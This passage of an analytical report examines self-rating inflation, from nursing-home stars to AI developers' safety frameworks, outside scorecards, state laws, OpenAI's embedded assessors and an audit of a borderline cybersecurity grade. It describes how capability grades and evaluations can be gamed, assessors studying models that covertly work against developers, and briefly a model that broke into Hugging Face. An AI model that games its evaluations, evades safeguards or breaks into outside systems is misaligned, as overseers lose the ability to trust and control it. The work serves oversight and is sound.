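American nursing homes provide enough data to estimate how many organisations inflate their ratings. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives each home between one and five stars. CMS starts with the inspectors' rating, then adds or removes stars based on two other ratings, for staffing and quality of care. In the period studied, those two ratings relied on the homes' own reports, so a home with three stars from inspectors could reach five through self-reporting.

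*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) studied 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, and homes with five stars made $16.88. Homes with more to gain were more likely to raise their rating through self-reporting. The share of homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while inspection ratings stayed flat. The flat inspection ratings are little evidence that care failed to improve, because CMS awards inspection stars largely by rank within each state, so their distribution hardly changes even if care improves everywhere.

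Comparisons between individual homes are more useful. Self-reported ratings correlated only weakly with inspection ratings from the same year (about 0.2), and slightly negatively with those from the next year (−0.09). If homes had really improved, inspectors should have noticed some improvement a year later, unless the two kinds of rating measure quite different things.

Han and colleagues then used patients' complaints to the state as a third measure. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five stars from inspectors averaged 2.4 complaints, while those with three stars from inspectors averaged 4.1. Homes with the same inspection rating mostly had similar numbers of complaints, whether or not their own reports had raised their overall rating.

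This suggests that the extra stars often meant little. However, CMS had already considered some of the complaints when it rated the homes, which may partly explain why the complaints matched the inspection ratings. Also, among homes with four stars from inspectors, those that had gained a fifth received significantly fewer complaints, which suggests that some of the self-reported improvements were real.

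To estimate how many homes inflated their ratings, the researchers first picked out 1,345 yearly records that looked honest because self-reporting had not raised the overall rating and complaints were below the median for homes with similar self-reported ratings. They fitted a statistical model to these records and used it to predict the highest plausible rating for each of the 3,033 suspect records. The actual rating was higher than predicted in 184 of the suspect records (6%), or in 379 (12.5%) with a less cautious margin for error. The published version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), gives a range of 6% to 8.5%.

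NIHCM (2017), a foundation whose grant programme supported the research, summarised the result as at least 6% of nursing homes, but the 184 records are only about 4% of all the records in the two groups. The researchers never observed a false report. Their cautious margins would miss homes that exaggerated slightly, but they built the model only from homes whose ratings had not risen, which could make a genuine rise look suspicious.

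Direct checks found misreporting to be much more common. Advisory Board (2021) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found inspectors had cited about 5,700 homes, more than a third of the country's total, for misreporting data on residents' wellbeing between 2017 and 2019. Nearly 800 of them had high overall scores. Federal auditors did not then look more closely at the rest of those homes' data. Both estimates can be right, because a home can misreport a fall or an injury without gaining a star.

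CMS could at least compare nursing homes' own reports with independent inspections. An AI developer that says its security meets a High standard usually publishes no outside result on the same scale.

### Scoring the frameworks criterion by criterion

Outside groups have started to rate AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

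Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders lacked provisions that competitors had written.

OpenAI scored 16%, one of its lowest results, for setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Only Meta scored higher, at 22%. A complete risk tolerance combines severity with probability, such as no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of causing a thousand deaths. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't state how likely such harm may be before it stops a release. Without that limit, readers cannot check a claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

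OpenAI scored even lower, 10%, on stating in words how secure a model must be at each level of capability. Google DeepMind scored 75% on the same criterion because it referred to RAND's security levels. OpenAI's highest score was 90%, for describing how it brings out a model's full abilities in testing. Its overall score of 33% therefore combines very different results, as the average did in the example of the ten security practices.

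### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their frameworks. Its 37 indicators cover six areas, including risk assessment, harm already done, governance and openness. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

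Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

The rankings are almost the same, which is mildly reassuring. But the assessments are not independent, because the institute based one of its six areas on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks, while other assessors also counted things such as safety research and reports on individual models.

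Grades from outside evaluators have category boundaries too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. Seven months later it scored 2.28 and received a C. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, so a fall of 0.03 was enough to lower its grade. The institute had added two indicators and one expert in the meantime, and either change could produce a difference that small.

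The published letters are consistent with rounding down. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+, but Anthropic would have moved up to a B−, because its score of 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 for that grade. Readers can work this out only because the institute publishes the scores beside the letters.

### Why a low outside score does not prove inflation

A difference between a company's description of itself and its outside score doesn't necessarily mean the company exaggerated. In April 2025, OpenAI announced "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimizing risk, yet Stelling and colleagues scored its framework at 33%. These could both be accurate, because OpenAI was comparing its new requirements with its old ones, while Stelling and colleagues were comparing the framework with practice in industries that have managed dangerous technology for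 decades.

The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Experts also disagree about what a good framework should contain, so a company may fall short of a criterion because it disagrees with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards date from before today's general-purpose systems and that no stable scientific consensus has replaced them.

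Secrecy can also produce a gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings. Suppose a developer has nine of ten important security controls but describes only three, because it doesn't want to help thieves. An insider would give it 90% and an outsider with only its public documents would give it 30%, though neither has exaggerated. This matters most for the security of a model's files, which the Future of Life Institute does not assess directly because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it or how they do it.

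The scores could also be too high, because a company may describe ten controls but have only three. The institute cannot verify what companies report and assumes that official statements are true. Stelling and colleagues likewise took the frameworks at face value.

MORSECORP's case was different because a third party had examined the company itself and used the same scale. An AI developer's claim would need the same kind of examination before anyone could call it inflated. A low outside score is still a reason not to rely on a company's self-rating, since it often means the company has not published enough for anyone to confirm that rating.

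### Writing to the criteria

Outside scorecards can be gamed too, most easily by writing what the scorers are looking for. Stelling and colleagues published their criteria, the reasons for all 780 individual scores and suggestions for improving each one. Readers can use this material to challenge the scores, but companies can also use it to work out which sentences to add. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", so a company can gain points by replacing the first phrase with the second.

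If the 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 75% would add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall score. Doing so for 20 criteria would add about 15 points, enough to lift a company from the median of 18% to OpenAI's 33%. The company could do this without adding a safeguard, because the researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. In their example, a developer earns credit for defining a capability threshold but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model.

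SaferAI, which assessed the twelve companies, had contributed to the framework of one of them, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this, and it isn't evidence that they favoured G42. But a framework written with the assessors' advice will naturally fit their firm views about what it should contain. That advice could make G42 safer or only make its document more complete, and the score doesn't show which.

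The Future of Life Institute's index is also vulnerable to gaming elsewhere. One of its indicators is whether a company answers the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies did. Others reward signing the European Union's code of practice or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company could improve on some of these without changing how it tests or protects a model. The effect is probably small because the experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, though this discretion also makes the grades harder for others to reproduce.

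Commitments written to meet the criteria can still matter. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a firm promise now carries some legal risk, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A published commitment also gives staff and critics something to cite when the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its test results.

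They also record that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. xAI released the model in July 2025 and published the final framework without those thresholds in August. An assessor who had scored the draft would have given xAI credit for limits it later dropped.

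## Checks that make a categorical rating harder to game

If nobody had kept the draft, outsiders would not know that xAI dropped its thresholds. Most checks on gaming similarly preserve or require evidence that a developer could otherwise discard. None of the six main checks addresses every form of gaming.

| Check | Boundary gaming | Redefinition | Reinterpretation | Rating inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
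| Publish the score and the threshold | Exposes near misses | No | No | Partly |
| Fix tests and the burden of proof in advance | Prevents much of it | No | No | Partly |
| Grade new models under old definitions too | No | Exposes it | No | Only if the old tests survive |
| Keep a dated change log with reasons | No | Exposes it | Only if the log covers interpretations | No |
| Get an independent second rating | Exposes it | No | Only if the raters also judge the duties | Exposes it |
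| Replace grades with probabilities | Partly | Partly | No | Only if events can settle the forecasts |

### Publishing the distance to the line

Suppose a model succeeds in 66 of 100 attempts at a hacking test, and the threshold for High is 70%. Readers who see only the grade learn that the model was rated below High, but if they also see the score, the threshold and the number of attempts, they can tell that the result is inconclusive, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 75%. If the model kept scoring 66%, the developer would need about 380 attempts to rule out 70% with 95% confidence, and more if the attempts repeated the same few tasks.

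OpenAI already publishes provisional thresholds for some of its biology tests, so secrecy is not always a good excuse for withholding them. But readers who can see the gap between a model's score and the threshold still can't see how hard the testers tried. A developer that discloses this gap gains most by lowering the score, through weak elicitation or a convenient choice of test, so it should also publish the tools and computing power it used and the number of runs it discarded.

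A safety margin can limit the damage from gaming. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to set thresholds with enough margin to allow for uncertainty. If serious danger starts at a score of 70, for example, the stricter grade could start at 60. Developers would have the same reason to game the threshold at 60. But in the earlier example no developer found it worthwhile to shift a score by more than 4 points, so any model that escaped the stricter grade would have a true score below 64, which is well below 70.

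### Fixing the test and the burden of proof

Before testing starts, a developer can write down which tests it will run, how many attempts it will allow, how it will score refusals and which faults justify a rerun. Established risk management follows the same order. Ziosi and colleagues describe organisations setting their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it sets the relevant performance levels in advance, but outsiders usually cannot confirm this.

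A developer could keep its tests private and still prove that it hadn't changed its test plan. It would first publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone can compute from the document and that changes if a word is altered. Months later, it could show the plan to an auditor, who would check that the code matched.

The plan should also set the grade a model gets when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that a model is below the line, a model exactly on the line gets the milder grade only 5% of the time, instead of 50%. But a model one standard deviation below the line gets the stricter grade 74% of the time in a single test, or 36% of the time if the developer averages four independent tests. Developers therefore have a reason to test more when they bear the burden of proof, and less when they get the benefit of the doubt.

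The plan also needs to set a minimum level of effort for bringing out a model's abilities, since OpenAI's framework treats the result of a single attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A developer can still choose easy tests at the start, especially if it knows how its previous model performed. It can also interpret "faulty run" loosely. An outsider should review the plan before testing, and the developer should log every run. If a test turns out to be flawed, the developer can add a better one and report both results.

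### Keeping old definitions alive

Grading each new model under both the old text and the new one takes little extra work when the same test results can be used for both. But comparing only the two latest versions can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for a High rating, initially 70, by 3 points in each of five revisions. The last two thresholds are 82 and 85, so a model that scores 80 is below High under both, even though it is 10 points above the original threshold. The developer should therefore keep the first version as a permanent reference. Readers can use an unfavourable grade under an old text to identify which change to examine, though the grade doesn't prove that the new text is wrong.

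A dated change log should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and any model near the threshold at the time. It should also record interpretations of the wording. If OpenAI had logged its narrower reading of the cybersecurity duty before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, critics could still have disputed the reading, but not its timing. OpenAI already includes a change log in its GPT-5.6 system card.

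A log only records a convenient change to a definition, but a delay before the change takes effect would remove much of the benefit. A looser definition could apply only to models whose training began after the change, while a stricter one could apply immediately. The developer could then gain an advantage only through unlogged interpretations or by giving reasons too general to check.

### Getting a second rating

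An independent rater can grade the same model without knowing the developer's grade. The rater and the developer should then publish how often their grades match and, when they differ, who rated the risk higher. Here is an invented set of 100 decisions.

| | Outsider: High | Outsider: below High |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: High | 4 | 1 |
| Developer: below High | 9 | 86 |

The raters agree on 90% of decisions, but because both put most models below High, they would agree on about 83% even if each handed out the same number of each grade at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here that is (0.90 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83), or about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

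The direction of the disagreements is more informative, since the developer gave the more lenient rating in nine of the ten. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this far in the developer's favour would happen about 1% of the time. Either the developer is lenient or the outsider is unusually strict, and a third rater could help show which.

At three areas per model, OpenAI would need more than 30 models to produce 100 decisions. Several outside raters could examine one borderline model much sooner. The developer could still influence the ratings by choosing lenient raters or controlling what they see. Raters who see only the evidence the developer selects may agree perfectly with the developer and repeat its mistakes. Someone else should therefore appoint the raters, and they should see the full test log.

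### Replacing grades with probabilities

A developer could publish a probability instead of a grade, such as a 2% chance that a model contributes to severe harm within a year. This would reveal differences that a word like "High" hides. But Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A developer could choose a figure from the low end of that range. The cheap-talk result also applies to numbers that no one can check.

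Forecasts about checkable events are more useful. A developer might give the chance that an outside team will get its model over the High threshold within three months. Readers can then score the forecast by the square of its error. If the developer believes the chance is 40% and says so, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it says 20%, the expected penalty rises to 0.28. Honesty gives the best expected score, but the difference is small, and a developer whose launch depends on the rating might ignore it unless the score affected something it valued.

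If developers gave probabilities instead of categories, readers could check over many forecasts whether events called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. But if a rule imposed stricter duties above 10%, developers would have a reason to say 9%, because the threshold would act as a new category boundary.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, leaves risk ratings to developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

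According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assign responsibility for decisions and describe what triggers an update. The developer must review it every year and post any material change within 30 days, with a brief justification.

The duty to comply makes reinterpretation legally risky, but redefinition is still easy because a developer can loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The ban on misleading statements might cover some boundary gaming, such as presenting the lowest of five scores as the only result. Investigators would need the test log to prove it, and the good-faith exception could protect an evaluator who was sincerely too optimistic.

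OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework is broader in one respect, since it counts harm starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its Tier 3 for cyber risk closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development at that tier and permits development to continue when OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. A breach of the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt may therefore fall outside SB 53's compliance rule, though a misleading claim about that duty could still break the law.

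Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, which guards against saturation at the top of a scale. OpenAI's May 2026 text has no cyber tier above Tier 3, which Astra appears to have reached in September, so OpenAI would need to add one. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and defines no tiers.

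The Code also requires a change log with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. OpenAI promises to publish its log within 30 days of an update and to assess the framework at least once a year. As in California, readers may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

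Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted report.

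Law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act and of the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". An auditor who checks only compliance could confirm that a developer followed its grading procedure without asking whether the grade was right. The developer also hires the auditor, so some of the incentive problem that affected credit ratings remains.

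Staff may know about discarded tests that an auditor never sees. Illinois therefore requires an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who made the report. California also protects whistleblowers, who can sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no such provisions. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the safety rules.

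### Promises too vague to break

A law that makes developers keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "outside experts will test every model before release" breaks the law if it skips one test. In its legal framework, OpenAI instead writes "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would be hard to violate. It also writes that risk assessments "may" take place throughout a model's life, and it qualifies safeguards with "as appropriate".

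In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. They found that the framework guarantees no mitigation. They also pointed out that the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive deploy models with more dangerous capabilities.

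A guarantee is a demanding standard, and a framework can influence a company without binding it completely, as when OpenAI paused some work on Astra under the same text. Discretion can also be useful when a danger differs from what the drafters expected. But Coggins and colleagues' test shows how little an outsider could enforce if OpenAI used all the discretion it gave itself.

Outside scorecards reward firm wording, but that pressure is probably weaker than the threat of a fine, which encourages vagueness. A law could address vagueness more directly by setting minimum contents for every framework, such as a numerical threshold, a named test and a stated consequence. The EU's demand for measurable tiers is a step towards this. However, lawmakers might choose a poor test, and developers would then optimise for it.

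### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has also started to let outsiders work inside the company. On 16 November 2026, it announced four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which was already one of its outside evaluators; METR and Transluce, non-profits that evaluate AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
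|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
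| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

The assessors can see much more than ordinary outside testers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Transluce will see raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

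OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

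Apollo has since become more critical. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo might therefore be unable to answer its main questions.

Apollo's assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish employees' statements unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently.

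Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The full report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so somebody above OpenAI's management will at least see it.

None of the published terms lets an assessor contest a grade. Transluce can take disputes about access, redactions and other conditions to executives and then to the board's committee. The assessments also concern alignment and safeguards, not whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. An assessor could find that a safeguard works less well than OpenAI claimed, and the board could then reverse a release decision, but this would be an indirect way to contest a grade.

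Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Embedded evaluations could cover categorical ratings, since "This model is below High in cybersecurity" is such a claim. Apollo also warns that this work may achieve little if the findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay is sensible when a finding could help attackers. But the fix may cover only the prompts the assessor tried, and SecureBio's retest left the same doubt open. Assessors should therefore publish their results from both before and after the fix.

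### Auditing a grade just below High

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron with a cybersecurity grade just below High. Its system card reports that Heron succeeded in 66 of 100 attempts, against a threshold of 70%. An auditor with access to the company's records asks eight questions.

1. What would a High grade have cost? The launch was nine days away, and the extra safeguards would have taken two months. This raises suspicion slightly, because the company had a strong motive. If the safeguards had already been in place, it would have had little to gain.
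2. How close was the result? With 100 attempts, 66% doesn't rule out a true rate of 70% or more, so the auditor has reason to continue. A score of 20% would have been reassuring unless the elicitation was poor.
3. When did the company set the threshold? A dated plan from three months before the test gives the same 70%. This lowers suspicion. A threshold that the company chose after seeing a score would have raised it sharply.
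4. How many times did the company run the test? It ran it three times, with 100 attempts each, and scored 74%, 71% and 66%. It discarded the first two runs because the test network had crashed during some attempts. But a crash makes an attempt fail, so it could only have lowered those scores. This raises suspicion more than any other answer. If the fault had let Heron read the solutions, the company would have been right to discard the runs.
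5. How hard did the testers try? They gave Heron the best tools available, and an outside team with a version without safeguards scored 65%. This lowers suspicion, whereas an outside score of 80% would have raised it.
6. Does the old definition give the same grade? The company hasn't changed its definition of High for two years, so redefinition played no part. A recent change that moved Heron below the line would have needed a convincing reason.
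7. Do independent raters agree? Three raters see all the records without knowing the company's grade. Two choose High and one chooses below High. This counts against the grade, but a split is unsurprising so close to the line. Three votes for High would have been more worrying.
8. Which duties did the company carry out? It applied the security controls for High anyway, but not the safeguards against misuse. This lowers suspicion a little, because the company gave up some of the benefit of the milder grade. If it had applied neither, the auditor would have learned little, since the grade required neither.

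The auditor should weigh the answers rather than just count the reassuring ones. The discarded runs matter most because leaving them out changed the result, and the company's reason for doing so is inadequate. Together, the three runs give 211 successes in 300 attempts, or 70.3%, just above the threshold.

The auditor can conclude that the company's evidence doesn't support its grade, but not that anyone cheated, because an engineer in a hurry might discard faulty runs without considering which way the fault pushed the score. Either way, the company should treat Heron as High while an outside team repeats the test under the original plan. If the new result is also close to 70%, even several hundred more attempts may not settle which grade is right, and Heron should keep the stricter one.
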